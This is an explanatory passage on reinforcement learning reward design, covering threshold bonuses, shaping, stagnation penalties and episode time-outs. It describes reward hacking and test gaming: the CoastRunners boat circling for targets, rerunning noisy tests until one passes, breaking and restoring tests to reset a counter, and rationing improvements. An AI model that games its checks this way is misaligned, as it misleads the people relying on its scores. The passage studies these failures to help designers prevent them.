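A designer may also pay the bonus once, at the end of the episode, if the final value of m is at least τ. The agent's attitude to risk then depends on where it stands. Suppose m is a running robot's average speed in metres per second, τ is 0.80, and the final speed is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. These are the chances of earning the bonus:

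| Position | Mean speed | Spread (σ) | Chance of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below τ | 0.70 | 0.05 | 2.3% |
| Below τ | 0.65 | 0.20 | 22.7% |
| Above τ | 0.90 | 0.05 | 97.7% |
| Above τ | 0.95 | 0.20 | 77.3% |

Below the threshold, the erratic policy is slower on average but about ten times as likely to earn the bonus. Above it, the agent instead gives up some average speed to be steady. The chance of success depends only on (μ − τ)/σ, the distance of the mean from the threshold in standard deviations. A larger spread moves this number closer to zero, which raises the chance of success when μ is below τ and lowers it when μ is above τ.

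Adding a task reward for speed weakens the effect. If the agent also receives its average speed as reward, the erratic policy in the first pair and the steady policy in the second are each better only when b exceeds about 0.25.

A threshold bonus can make an agent take risks below the threshold and avoid them above it, even within one task. Suppose the editing agent has one edit left, and its only reward is a bonus of 10 for finishing with at least 80 passing tests. If 70 tests pass now, a safe fix would bring the total to 75, while a rewrite has a 30% chance of reaching 80 and otherwise leaves 20. The rewrite has an expected bonus of 3 and the fix earns nothing, so the agent chooses the rewrite. If 82 tests already pass, a rewrite with a 90% chance of reaching 100 and a 10% chance of leaving 20 would raise the expected number of passing tests to 92. But it would lower the expected bonus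 from 10 to 9, so the agent leaves the program alone.

If the designer gives the bonus only the first time m reaches τ, the agent still takes risks below the threshold, but afterwards it no longer needs to avoid risk to keep receiving the bonus.

People with sales targets also respond to the timing of a threshold. *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts* (Oyer, 1998) studied manufacturing firms, where the pay of salespeople and executives typically does not rise linearly with revenue. Beyond the ordinary business cycle, sales were higher at the end of the firm's fiscal year and lower at the beginning than in the middle. This fits with people adjusting their effort, prices and the timing of customers' orders to when the firm counts sales. A reinforcement learning agent has a similar incentive if it earns bonuses at regular intervals in a task that never restarts. If each episode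 starts afresh, as it does for the editing agent, the agent cannot move gains from the next episode into the current one. The data also cover whole firms and people who can plan for next year's target, so they support the general point about timing but do not predict what a trained agent will do.

### Weak feedback far from the threshold

A single threshold bonus is hard to learn from, like a reward that arrives only when every test passes. Booth, Knox and colleagues note that designers often replace such pass-or-fail rewards with denser ones, which they tune by trial and error. The table shows how much the robot gains from a slightly higher average speed, with the spread fixed at 0.05 and the threshold at 0.80.

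| Mean speed | Chance of the bonus | Gain from raising the mean by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.003% | 0.004 points |
| 0.70 | 2.3% | 1.3 points |
| 0.80 | 50% | 7.9 points |
| 0.90 | 97.7% | 0.9 points |

At a mean of 0.60, the agent earns the bonus only about once in 32,000 episodes, too rarely to learn much from it. The agent learns equally little from the bonus when its mean is well above the threshold, because it then earns the full bonus in nearly every episode.

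At a mean of 0.70, becoming more erratic increases the chance of success more than becoming faster does. Raising the spread from 0.05 to 0.06 adds 2.5 percentage points, while raising the mean by 0.01 adds 1.3. An agent that makes small changes to its policy and keeps those that raise its return may therefore become more erratic before it becomes faster.

### Targets that come back

The best-known exploit of a repeatable bonus comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how researchers trained an agent on the game's score, assuming a high score would mean finishing quickly. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course.

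The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players. Its score was also higher than any possible by completing the course in the normal way. The agent had therefore found a better policy for the reward it received, and more training would not have made it return to racing.

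This exploit is easier than repeatedly breaking and fixing tests because the targets return by themselves. Suppose the full course has 40 targets of equal value. An agent in the lagoon passes that total on its fourteenth lap and can keep scoring.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy, which can happen when a reward is not potential-based. But in OpenAI's account, the score was the reward the agent trained on, with no separate reward for finishing quickly. In that case, rewarding each target only once would end the circling, but an agent could still collect every target without finishing well, so the designer would also have to reward the race result. OpenAI suggested learning from human players, having people judge some episodes, or transferring what an agent had learned about goals in other racing games.

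The soccer robot is another standard example of a repeatable bonus. A designer rewards the robot for touching the ball, because a player has to reach the ball before it can do anything useful. *Reinforcement Learning* describes a hypothetical failure in which the agent learns to touch the ball, move off it and touch it again instead of trying to win. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known shaping "bugs" to rewards that are not potential-based. A contact bonus is such a reward, since the agent earns b for gaining contact and receives no penalty for losing it.

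The potential-based fix sets Φ to b while the robot touches the ball and to zero otherwise. Touching the ball then gives a reward of γb, and losing it on the next step gives a reward of −b, which cancels the gain after discounting. The robot also loses contact when it shoots, so early in training it receives an immediate penalty for every shot, even though the best policy is unchanged.

*Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026) describes a soccer robot trained with both progress rewards and a threshold bonus. The robot receives rewards for approaching the ball, facing it and moving it closer to the goal, a penalty at each step, and a bonus of 10 when the ball crosses into the goal. If the robot knocks the ball toward the goal, it receives no penalty for the increased distance between itself and the ball. It can then earn another approach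 reward by catching up, but only after moving the ball in the right direction.

The bonus depends on the ball's estimated position, so the robot can receive it without scoring. The designers therefore count real goals separately from the training reward. A bad position estimate could also look like progress, so they give the progress rewards only while the robot has the ball continuously in view, and penalise it for losing sight of the ball.

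When test results are noisy, an agent can earn even a once-only bonus by rerunning the tests until it gets a lucky result. Suppose the editing agent's program passes 76 tests on average, and each test run has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. A single run has a 2.3% chance of reaching the threshold of 80, but the chance that at least one of 50 runs reaches it is 68%. The designer can reduce this risk by requiring the average of several runs to reach the threshold.

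### Paying once and remembering it

To give a bonus only once, the designer needs a flag that records whether the agent has already received it. The flag has to be part of the state, as does the best value so far when the agent is rewarded for setting a new record. An agent that cannot observe the flag learns an average value for crossing the threshold, which is too low for the first crossing and too high for a second.

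Flags make the state larger. Ten subgoals that the agent can complete in any order have 1,024 combinations of flags. If the agent has to complete them in a fixed order, a count from 0 to 10 is enough. Each flag also has to identify the right thing. In the boat race, if the game created a new object every time a target reappeared, flags attached to the objects would fail, but flags attached to the targets' positions would still work.

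Giving a bonus only once stops the agent from collecting it repeatedly, but the bonus can still change which route the agent prefers. Suppose a direct route reaches the goal in 20 steps, and another takes 24 because it passes a subgoal on step 10. The goal gives a reward of 100 and γ is 0.99. Without a bonus, the direct route has a return of 82.6 and the detour 79.4. A once-only bonus of 5 at the subgoal adds 4.6 to the detour's return, making the detour the better route. Any bonus above about 3.6 is enough to reverse the preference.

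If every successful route passes through the subgoal and there is no discounting, the bonus adds the same amount to each route's return. With discounting, the agent gets more from the bonus by reaching the subgoal sooner, even if doing so reduces later rewards. This is why the patching policy in the first section outscored rebuilding.

### Subgoal counts as a potential

Using the number of completed subgoals as a potential removes this preference. The flags grid that Ng and colleagues tested in 1999 shows how it works. The agent has to pick up four numbered flags in order and then reach the goal, paying 1 for each step, and the state includes the flags it has collected. Klassen gives the potential as

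Φ(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5)/5)·t,

where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal.

The formula divides the route into five legs of equal length, four ending at a flag and the last at the goal. After n flags, 5 − n legs remain, and subtracting 0.5 treats the agent as halfway along the current one. The result is a rough estimate of the return the agent can still expect.

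If t is 20, the potential starts at −18, rises by 4 with each flag to reach −2 after the fourth, and is zero at the goal. The agent therefore earns four shaping rewards of 4 and a last one of 2, on top of its step costs. These rewards total 18 whichever route it takes, so the shaping cannot make a detour worthwhile. Steps between flags leave the potential unchanged, so the shaping gives no guidance there about which way to go. Ng and colleagues also tried a more finely tuned potential on this grid.

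A subgoal count differs from a once-only bonus when the agent fails. Grześ's rule sets the final potential to zero, so the last step gives the agent whatever part of the 18 it has not yet received. An agent whose episode ends after three flags has already received 12 and gets the other 6 on the last step. An agent that collects no flags gets all 18 on the last step. The total shaping reward is the same for every policy, even with discounting. This keeps the shaping from changing which policy is best, but it also means that until the agent starts reaching the goal, its return is the same whether it collects some flags or none.

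### Taking the bonuses back after a success

*ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) proposed a compromise that lets the agent keep its bonuses when it fails. The method trains an agent to follow instructions in BabyAI, a set of simulated grid worlds. The agent receives a reward only when it completes the full instruction, such as "put the red ball next to the green key". ELLA adds a bonus λ whenever the agent completes a simpler instruction that helps, such as going to the red ball.

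The method gives the agent a bonus of λ at most once per simple instruction in each episode, and never more than λ on a single step. If the agent completes the main task, the method subtracts all the bonuses it has earned, adjusted for discounting, from the last step's reward. λ has to be small enough that collecting bonuses alone earns less than completing the task.

As an example, suppose λ is 0.25, γ is 0.99, and the agent earns bonuses on steps 10 and 20 before completing the task on step 40. The last step subtracts

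0.25 × (0.99⁻³⁰ + 0.99⁻²⁰) = 0.64.

This penalty is larger than the 0.50 the agent received because it comes later and is discounted more. After discounting, the two cancel exactly, so a successful episode has the same return as it would without shaping, and the agent gains nothing from a detour past an extra subgoal.

Mirchandani and colleagues could have subtracted the bonuses after failures too, which would also preserve the best policies. They chose not to, because every failed attempt would then return zero, and the agent would lose the feedback it needs early in training. Instead, they require

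λ < γ^H·r_H / G,

where H is the maximum length of an episode, r_H is the task reward for succeeding at the last possible moment, and G is the number of simple instructions. Even if the agent earned every bonus, their total would be less than the discounted reward for the slowest success.

The bound can be very tight. One of the paper's tasks has a limit of 128 steps and 36 simple instructions, and gives a reward between 2 and 20 for success, depending on speed. With γ = 0.99, the bonus λ has to be below about 0.015. A designer who knows more about the task can use a larger bonus. For example, if an optimal agent never needed more than 40 steps, λ could be as high as 0.27.

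The proof includes the episode's history in the state so that the reward can depend on which bonuses the agent has already earned. It covers only states from which the agent can still complete the task. It also assumes that the agent can choose with certainty between completing the task and collecting bonuses. When success depends partly on luck, the bonuses can still change which of two policies ranks higher. Suppose success is worth 2 and a full set of bonuses is worth 0.5. One policy succeeds 55% of the time and earns no bonuses when it fails, for an average return of 1.10. Another succeeds 50% of the time and earns the full set whenever it fails, for an average of 1.25. The less successful policy has the higher return, even though the bonuses are worth less than success, in keeping with the idea behind the bound. The smaller λ is, the less success the agent will give up for bonuses.

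In experiments with three training runs per method, ELLA learned faster than an unshaped agent in four of six environments. It helped where the simple instructions divided a long search into parts. In one environment, the agent had to find a key of the right colour before it could open a door, and random exploration rarely got that far. ELLA made no difference where going to an object was almost the whole task, and very little difference where there were more than 1.5 million possible instructions.

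To recognise when the agent has completed a simple instruction, ELLA uses a classifier trained on 15,000 positive and 15,000 negative examples, which was 99% accurate on a balanced test set. With only 100 examples, accuracy fell to 66% and the bonuses were too noisy for the agent to learn properly. A second classifier learns during training which simple instructions help with which tasks, by keeping those that successful attempts have in common. At the start it treats all of them as helpful, which encourages the agent to explore widely but also rewards it for irrelevant steps.

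### Ladders of thresholds

Splitting one bonus into several smaller ones at different levels gives the agent feedback over a wider range. Suppose the running robot earns a fifth of the bonus at each of 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 metres per second, again judged on its final speed. If that speed has a mean of 0.60 and a spread of 0.05, raising the mean by 0.01 adds about 2% of the total bonus, compared with 0.004% for the single threshold.

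The ladder also reduces the incentive to gamble. The steady policy with a mean of 0.70 earns 50% of the total bonus on average, and the erratic one with a mean of 0.65 earns 42%. With a single threshold at 0.80, the erratic policy earned far more than the steady one. Adding levels brings the reward closer to a reward for the metric itself. A finely spaced ladder that gives each bonus only once is a record reward. If it gives the bonus at every upward crossing, it is a one-sided delta, with the same incentive to lower the metric and raise it again.

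*Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether partial credit of this kind improves a language model that writes programs. In competitive programming, a program has to give the right answers within limits on time and memory. A simple method that tries every possibility may pass small tests but take too long on large ones. Zheng and colleagues trained separate copies of the same model with six different rewards. Each reward was 1 if the program passed every test below a certain input size and 0 otherwise. The size limits were 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 characters, and the strictest reward had no limit.

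They then ran all the models on the same complete sets of tests. On hard problems, stricter rewards led to fewer programs that ran out of time or memory but more that gave wrong answers or crashed. The share of problems solved hardly changed. The trade-off appeared on problems near the limit of a model's ability, which meant hard problems for a model with 32 billion parameters and already medium ones for a model with 7 billion.

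A program that runs out of time may also contain an error that the time limit hides. To check for this, Zheng and colleagues made the time limit 100 times as long for these programs. A language model, with some manual review, then judged those that still did not finish. They reclassified 5% to 32% of the timeouts as incorrect programs, but the trade-off remained.

Two models' attempts to simulate bars falling through a grid show how a threshold affects what a model does when its first idea fails. One model was trained only on the smallest tests and the other on all of them. Both began with the same fast method, which gave wrong answers. The model trained on the smallest tests switched to a slow simulation and solved the problem in all five attempts. The model trained on all the tests failed all five, and in the attempt that Zheng and colleagues describe, it kept adjusting the fast method.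 On a different problem, where the slow method ran out of time, the model trained on all the tests succeeded in one of five attempts by finding a faster method, and the other model succeeded in none.

For the ladder, Zheng and colleagues paid a sixth of the reward for each of the six levels a program passed. A program that handled inputs of up to 10,000 characters but failed on larger ones earned 3/6. They also tried a continuous version based on the size, s, of the smallest test that a program failed. For sizes from 100 to 1,000,000 characters, the reward was

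(log₁₀ s − 2)/4.

Both versions gave a smoother reward during training, but the finished models had the same trade-off as those trained with single thresholds. Neither version solved more problems, and the continuous one did slightly worse. One possible reason is that it puts little weight on the largest tests. A program that first fails at 900,000 characters earns 0.99 under the continuous version, but 0.67 under the ladder. Each version was tested in only one training run, on the larger model.

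Zheng and colleagues explain the result with a calculation about combined optima. The ladder pays exactly the average of the six single-threshold rewards, because a program that passes a higher level also passes all the lower ones. They then consider a simplified form of training that maximises reward but charges the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. If the starting model writes program y with probability π₀(y), the best policy for a reward R is

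π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(R(y)/β),

where β sets the size of the charge and the symbol ∝ means that the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. Averaging rewards inside the exponential is the same as multiplying the corresponding policies and taking a root. The best policy for the ladder is therefore the geometric mean of the best policies for the single thresholds, rescaled in the same way.

An invented example has two thresholds, one that slow programs can pass and one that only fast programs can pass. The ladder gives a bonus of one half for each threshold passed, and β is 0.5.

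| Program | Starting model | Loose threshold | Strict threshold | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 60% | 16.9% | 36.6% | 27.9% |
| Correct but slow | 30% | 62.3% | 18.3% | 37.9% |
| Correct and fast | 10% | 20.8% | 45.1% | 34.3% |

For fast programs, the square root of 0.208 × 0.451 is 0.306. Repeating this for the other rows and rescaling gives the last column. The ladder's policy lies between the other two because it combines the same information about which tests a program passes.

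Zheng and colleagues acknowledge two limits of the calculation. Their training had no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a geometric mean does not have to lie on the line between the policies it combines. The calculation also cannot explain why the trade-off exists. In the example, the strict threshold produces the most programs that are both correct and fast, but in the experiment, models trained with each threshold solved about the same share of hard problems.

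Zheng and colleagues suspect that the form of the partial credit matters less than the lack of information about why a program failed. In another experiment, they gave the model its failed program and statistics from the test run, and trained it on new attempts as well. On the full benchmark, the larger model solved 62.6% of problems on the first try, compared with 61.5% with ordinary training and 61.2% with extra attempts but without the information. This training reduced both kinds of failure, which neither form of partial credit did. The gains were smaller and less consistent for the smaller model and for a version of the larger one that could run code while solving a problem.

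## Penalties for making no progress

An agent that stops improving earns nothing more from a delta reward or a one-time bonus, but it loses nothing either. Designers who want it to keep working can charge it for lack of progress, and they have four devices for doing so:

- A step cost charges a fixed amount for every step. It measures time.
- An inaction penalty charges the agent for doing nothing. It measures behaviour, whatever the results.
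- A stagnation penalty charges the agent when the metric has not improved for k steps. It measures results.
- A stagnation cut-off also waits for k steps without improvement, but then ends the episode. The agent loses the rewards it could still have earned and escapes the costs it would still have paid.

The table gives illustrative figures for all four, applied to the patching and rebuilding policies from the first section over 50 undiscounted edits. The step cost is 0.1, the stagnation penalty is 2 with k = 3, and "improvement" means beating the best test count so far. The count of stagnant edits restarts after each stagnation penalty.

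| Device | Patching | Rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| Step cost | −5 | −5 |
| Inaction penalty | 0 | 0 |
| Stagnation penalty | −26 | −24 |
| Stagnation cut-off | Ends at edit 13 with 55 tests passing | Ends at edit 3 with 10 tests passing |

The step cost is the same for both policies because both use all 50 edits, and the inaction penalty never applies because both keep editing. Without discounting, the stagnation penalty slightly favours rebuilding. At γ = 0.9 it favours patching (−2.05 for patching, −4.28 for rebuilding) because rebuilding incurs its first three penalties before its first gain. The cut-off is the most harmful because rebuilding needs eleven edits before it beats the original score, so any k of 11 or less rules out the better policy.

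An inaction penalty is the easiest of the four to avoid without doing anything useful. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework to Minimize Reward Latency in Quantitative Trading* (Nawaz, 2025) penalises a stock-trading agent that holds its position more than three times in a row. Any trade ends the run of holds, whether or not it makes money. It is unclear whether the penalty improved trading, because the thesis's text and table contradict each other on how the largest penalty affected profit.

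### Why the agent has to see the counter

Suppose the editing agent is considering an edit that prepares for a later repair but makes no new tests pass. The edit brings no penalty if the agent's last edit was an improvement, but it brings the penalty of 2 if neither of the last two edits was an improvement.

An agent that can't see how many edits have passed since its last improvement learns an average penalty per edit that depends on its own behaviour. If it never improves, it is penalised on every third edit, which averages 0.67 per edit, but if it improves on every second edit, it is never penalised. The same edit therefore appears to carry a different penalty as the policy changes, and experience stored from an earlier policy becomes misleading.

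*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) analysed the same problem when the agent can't see how much time is left. In one example, the agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump into a trap. The jump gives a reward of 1, but each later step in the trap gives a reward of -1. The best policy is to wait and jump on the last step, but an agent can't learn this without knowing how much time is left. Adding the remaining time to the inputs of a standard learning algorithm improved its performance and stability on many of 19 simulated control tasks. When the algorithm had neither this input nor discounting, training often failed drastically.

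For a stagnation penalty with k = 3, the state must include a counter that takes the values 0, 1 and 2. This counter is a simple reward machine, which *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) describes as a finite-state automaton that summarises the history a reward depends on. If improvement means beating the best score so far, the state must also include that score. A cut-off requires the same counter, since otherwise the episode seems to end at random.

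### When quitting pays

A charge for lack of progress can make it profitable to give up. Suppose a goal is worth G and lies n steps away, each step costs c, and the agent can leave immediately by paying q. Without discounting, continuing returns G − nc and leaving returns −q, so the agent quits if

G − nc < −q.

With a goal reward of G = 3, n = 40 steps to the goal, a penalty of c = 0.1 per step and a penalty of q = 0.5 for quitting, continuing returns 3 − 4 = −1 and quitting returns −0.5. The agent therefore quits, although it could reach the goal every time. It would continue if the goal were fewer than 35 steps away, or if the step penalty were below 0.0875. With γ = 0.99, the step penalty would have to be below about 0.076, because discounting reduces the goal reward, which comes at the end, more than the penalties along the way.

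If the agent reaches the goal with probability p, the first term becomes pG. At n = 20, an agent that always succeeds earns 1 and should continue, but one that succeeds less than half the time does better by leaving. During training, the penalty depends on how many steps the current policy takes, not how many the best policy would take. An untrained agent that takes 200 steps to reach a goal 20 steps away loses 20 in step penalties. It can learn to quit long before it learns the way to the goal, even though the reward ranks the trained policies correctly.

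Designers can create such an exit by accident when they combine a per-step penalty with a stagnation cut-off. If five steps without improvement end the episode, the agent can leave by idling for five steps, for a total penalty of 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which is the q in the example. One repair is to also penalize an agent that gives up for the steps it would have had left. With a limit of 50 steps, the total penalty for leaving would then be 5, and the agent would prefer to continue at −1.

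The best-known illustration is in *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter in the third edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*. An agent moves through a grid of four by three squares, one of them blocked. Two squares are exits, worth +1 and −1. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to either side with probability 0.1 each. The best policy depends on the reward for every other square, and the chapter gives these cases among others:

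| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Head for the nearest exit, even if it is worth −1 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to +1 and risk slipping into −1 |
| −0.04 | Take a longer, safer route |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk, even if this means walking into a wall repeatedly |
| Above 0 | Avoid both exits forever |

Suppose the goal gives reward G and is n steps away, the bad exit gives penalty q and is m steps away, and each step adds a penalty c. Quitting then carries a total penalty of q + mc, so the agent quits if c exceeds (G + q)/(n − m). From the starting square, the −1 exit is four moves away and the +1 exit is five, so the threshold would be 2/1 = 2 if every move worked. Slips lower the threshold, and the agent already heads for the −1 exit at a penalty of 1.63 per step.

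Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, draws the policy for each case. At the harshest step penalties, the agent goes from the start along the edge of the grid and into the −1 exit. In Gao's drawing, the agent still heads for +1 from the square directly beside that exit, but solving the equations for the grid shows that this is optimal only up to a penalty of about 1.65 per step. Above that, the agent steps into the −1 exit from that square too.

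### Resetting the counter and rationing gains

A stagnation penalty has no effect on an agent that can produce "improvements" whenever it needs them. If improvement means beating the previous step, the editing agent can break one test and restore it. With a signed, undiscounted delta the two changes cancel, so the agent loses nothing and the counter goes back to zero. It can repeat this until the episode ends without ever paying the penalty. (This exploit and the next are deductions from the reward rule, not observed cases.)

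Noise can reset the counter even when the agent makes no progress. Suppose each test count has an independent, normally distributed error and the edits change nothing. The agent is then penalized after three edits only if four successive counts are in decreasing order, which has a probability of 1/24. Without noise, it would be penalized every time.

If only new records count as improvements, the agent can't avoid the penalty by making the metric worse and then restoring it. The earlier remedies for noise, averaging readings and ignoring small gains, also work here. But if noise makes one reading too good, it sets a record that is hard to beat, and the agent may be penalized while it makes real progress.

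An agent can also avoid the penalty by spreading out real improvements. If it has found repairs for 16 tests and makes them all in one edit, the counter resets only once. If it instead makes one repair on every third edit, the counter never reaches 3, and the agent avoids the penalty for the whole 50-edit episode. Showing the agent the counter makes the penalty learnable, but it also lets the agent see exactly when it needs to make the next repair.

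The ratchet effect in economics creates a similar reason to hold back. Weitzman (1980) showed in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* that an enterprise has to weigh the reward for better results now against the higher targets that follow.

Rationing improvements delays the delta reward, so it lowers the agent's return more when the agent discounts heavily. It helps most when the agent expects to run out of improvements before the episode ends and cannot stop without a penalty. Without rationing, an agent that has repaired everything it can would incur the stagnation penalty every three edits until the episode ends.

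A designer can remove the incentive to ration progress by granting time in proportion to each gain. Each newly passing test adds k steps to an allowance instead of resetting a counter, and the penalty applies only when the allowance runs out. Repairing ten tests at once then adds as much time as repairing them one by one, so the agent gains nothing by waiting. The allowance must grow only when the number of passing tests exceeds its previous maximum, or the agent could get more time by breaking and restoring tests. The state must include the remaining allowance, and capping the allowance would bring back some of the incentive to ration.

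### Penalties that stop exploration

Malegaonkar and colleagues found that a very small penalty can stop learning altogether, even when trying is worthwhile. Their main test was MysteryPath, a grid with an invisible path from a starting square to a visible goal. Stepping off the path sends the agent back to the start. The path stays the same throughout an episode, so the agent has to find it by trial and error and remember it.

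The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. In one version, it also lost 1/128 for each step off the path, where 128 is the maximum number of steps in an episode. Even an agent that stepped off the path every time would lose only 1 in total.

They trained five kinds of neural network with memory and one without, with ten runs of 20 million steps for each setting. They also tested two exploration bonuses. E3B rewards the agent for observations unlike those it has already seen in the episode. NovelD rewards the agent for moving from a familiar observation to a more novel one, but only the first time it reaches that observation in an episode. The table shows the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal.

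| Network | No penalty or bonus | Penalty | Penalty and E3B | Penalty and NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

With the penalty and no bonus, every network failed. The agents stopped falling and stayed on squares they had learned were safe until time ran out. Their actions remained highly random, but only within the safe area. Because they never reached the goal, they never received the reward that would have justified the risk.

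This follows from the quitting condition, where q is 0 because staying on safe squares carries no penalty. An agent that falls 14 times in an episode loses about 0.11 in penalties, so it needs to reach the goal in more than 11% of episodes to do better than staying put. At the start of training, its chance of reaching the goal is close to zero.

Malegaonkar and colleagues say the penalty leaves the optimum unchanged because falls are avoidable, which is true for an agent that knows the path. An agent that has to discover the path will usually fall several times, so the penalty lowers its best expected return, but trying is still far better than waiting. With E3B, the GatedDeltaNet agents fell about seven times per episode, losing about 0.05 in penalties, and reached the goal in roughly 60% of episodes.

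Both bonuses got the agents moving again, and the first successes in evaluation came within 10,000 steps. Networks that could remember the path then did far better than they had with neither penalty nor bonus. The network without memory gained almost nothing because it could not use what it found.

Averaged over all steps, E3B's bonus was 2.6 times the penalty for one fall, and NovelD's was only 0.3 times. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that a bonus doesn't have to exceed the penalty to restart learning. The averages are weak evidence for this, because NovelD gives a bonus on relatively few steps. If it gave one on every tenth step, for instance, an average of 0.3 would mean a bonus of three times the penalty on those steps.

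In another version, the agent earned about 0.0008 each time it re-entered a square it had already visited, and this small reward was almost as harmful as the penalty. With discounting, these rewards could total at most 0.16, compared with 1 for reaching the goal. Without a bonus, success still fell to between 0.02 and 0.07 for the networks with memory.

Rewarding progress worked much better than penalizing failure. When the agent earned 0.1 for each step forward along the part of the path it had confirmed, average success across the five networks with memory rose from 0.16 to 0.49 without any exploration bonus. Adding the E3B exploration bonus lowered average success to 0.39. Neither the progress reward nor E3B is potential-based, so either could change which policy is best.

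A similar penalty caused no such collapse in MemoryS13, a task in which the agent sees an object, walks down a corridor and has to pick the matching object at a junction. The penalty was 1/845 per move. Three of the networks with memory stayed at a success rate of about 0.50, the level of random guessing. The success rates of the other two fell slightly, from 0.76 to 0.68 and from 0.86 to 0.79, with large differences between runs.

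In the main text, Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of a safe way to avoid penalties in MemoryS13. Their appendix contradicts this, since the agent can use a "done" action that carries no penalty and leaves it safe. A better explanation is that guessing at the junction succeeds half the time, giving an expected reward of 0.5, while even a walk of 100 moves would incur a total penalty of only 0.12. An untrained agent therefore already has a reason to walk to the junction, whereas in MysteryPath it has almost no chance of success until it has learned a good deal.

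### Treating a time-out as a true end

Episodes also end because the designer limits their length. The effect on the agent depends on how the learning algorithm values the final state. After an ordinary step, many algorithms update their estimate toward

r + γV(s′),

where V(s′) is the estimated return from the next state. Using one estimate to improve another in this way is called bootstrapping. After a true end nothing follows, so the target is r alone.

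Pardo and colleagues distinguish two cases. If the real task has a deadline, the time-out is a true end, and the agent should see how much time is left. If the limit exists only to give the agent varied experience during training, the algorithm should bootstrap at the time-out as if the episode had continued.

One experiment compared three ways of handling time-outs on a small grid with two goals, which gave rewards of 50 and 20. Each move gave a reward of -1, staying still gave 0, and the episode ended after three steps. An agent that treated time-outs as true ends but did not receive the remaining time as input always headed for the closest goal, even when it could not arrive in time. An agent that received the remaining time went to the closest goal if it could arrive in time and otherwise stayed still. An agent that bootstrapped at time-outs learned to head for the goal with the reward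 of 50, which is the best policy when there is no deadline.

The choice also affects how an agent moves. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot earns reward for moving forward without falling. When the robot could observe the time and episodes ended after 300 steps, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance. It would have fallen if the episode had continued. A robot trained with bootstrapping on episodes of only 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps.

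Bootstrapping at time-outs also helped in other experiments on simulated robots. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that it raised total reward by about 10% to 20% on flat and rough ground. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports large improvements for two robots that often reached the time limit, and notes that researchers often don't document whether they bootstrap at time-outs.

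An agent has a reason to seek or avoid a stagnation cut-off only if the algorithm treats it as a true end of the episode instead of bootstrapping from the last state's value. Suppose a stuck agent receives a penalty of 0.1 per step and γ is 0.99, so being stuck forever has a value of −0.1/(1 − 0.99) = −10. A true end replaces this value with 0, so the agent benefits from triggering the cut-off. With bootstrapping, the value stays at −10 and the agent gains nothing. If the agent instead expects further gains worth 5, a true end removes them and so deters stagnation, while bootstrapping removes this deterrent. Designers should therefore bootstrap if the cut-off is only meant to save computing time, and treat it as a true end if it is meant to punish stagnation.

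In potential-based shaping, Grześ's rule that the final state has zero potential applies when the algorithm treats the episode as over. If the algorithm bootstraps at a time-out, the last state should keep its ordinary potential, because the estimated future return already accounts for the later loss of that potential.

### How the sign of the reward affects episode length

A reward that is always positive encourages the agent to prolong the episode, and one that is always negative encourages it to end the episode, because everything after a true end counts as zero. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these effects survival bias and termination bias. The editing agent that earned 2,700 by leaving its program unfinished was an example of survival bias.

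The reward formula itself can cause the bias, even without a deliberate step cost or bonus. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found this in a method that trains agents to imitate an expert. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a given step came from the expert. Two common rewards are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive.

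In one example, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A fully trained discriminator gives these two steps rewards of about 0.30 and 0.48, and gives a step back from state 2 to state 1 a reward close to zero. With γ = 0.99, copying the expert earns a discounted return of 0.77. Going back once and then finishing earns 1.06, because the agent collects the first reward twice. The expert's route would earn more only if the first reward were below about 0.01.

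In Hopper, where the robot has to avoid falling, the positive bias happens to help. Kostrikov and colleagues used an untrained discriminator that always output D = 0.5, so every step earned the same positive reward. Without any information from the expert, the robot still reached about a third of the expert's score. A good score under such a reward is therefore poor evidence that the agent has learned to imitate the expert.

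The same bias prevented learning when Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to reach a block, or push it next to another, as quickly as possible. With the positive reward, the arm failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations.

Their repair adds a state that the agent enters after the end and never leaves, and learns a reward for it from the demonstrations. If this reward is r_a per step, the end of an episode is worth

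γ·r_a/(1 − γ)

on top of the last step's reward. Ending is then attractive or costly according to what the expert did, and no longer worth zero by default. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned the tasks. In practice, Kostrikov and colleagues let the algorithm learn the value step by step, because inserting the formula directly made training much less stable.

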